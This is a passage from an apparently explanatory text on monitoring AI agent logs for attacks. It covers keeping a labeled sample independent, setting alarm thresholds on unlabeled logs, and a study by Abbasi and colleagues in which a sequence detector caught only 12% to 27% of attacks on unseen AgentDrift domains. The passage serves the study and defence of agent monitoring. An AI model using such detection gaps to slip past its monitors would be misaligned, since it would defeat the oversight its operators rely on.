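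The real sample should stay out of training and tuning so that it remains an independent check. The company can set the alarm threshold on other logs, even unlabeled ones, by choosing a score that only a manageable share of runs exceeds. This limits the number of alarms but doesn't make the detector better at ranking runs. When Abbasi and colleagues reset thresholds this way for AgentDrift domains that the detectors had not seen in training, the sequence detector found only 12% to 27% of the attacks at an assumed attack rate of 2%.
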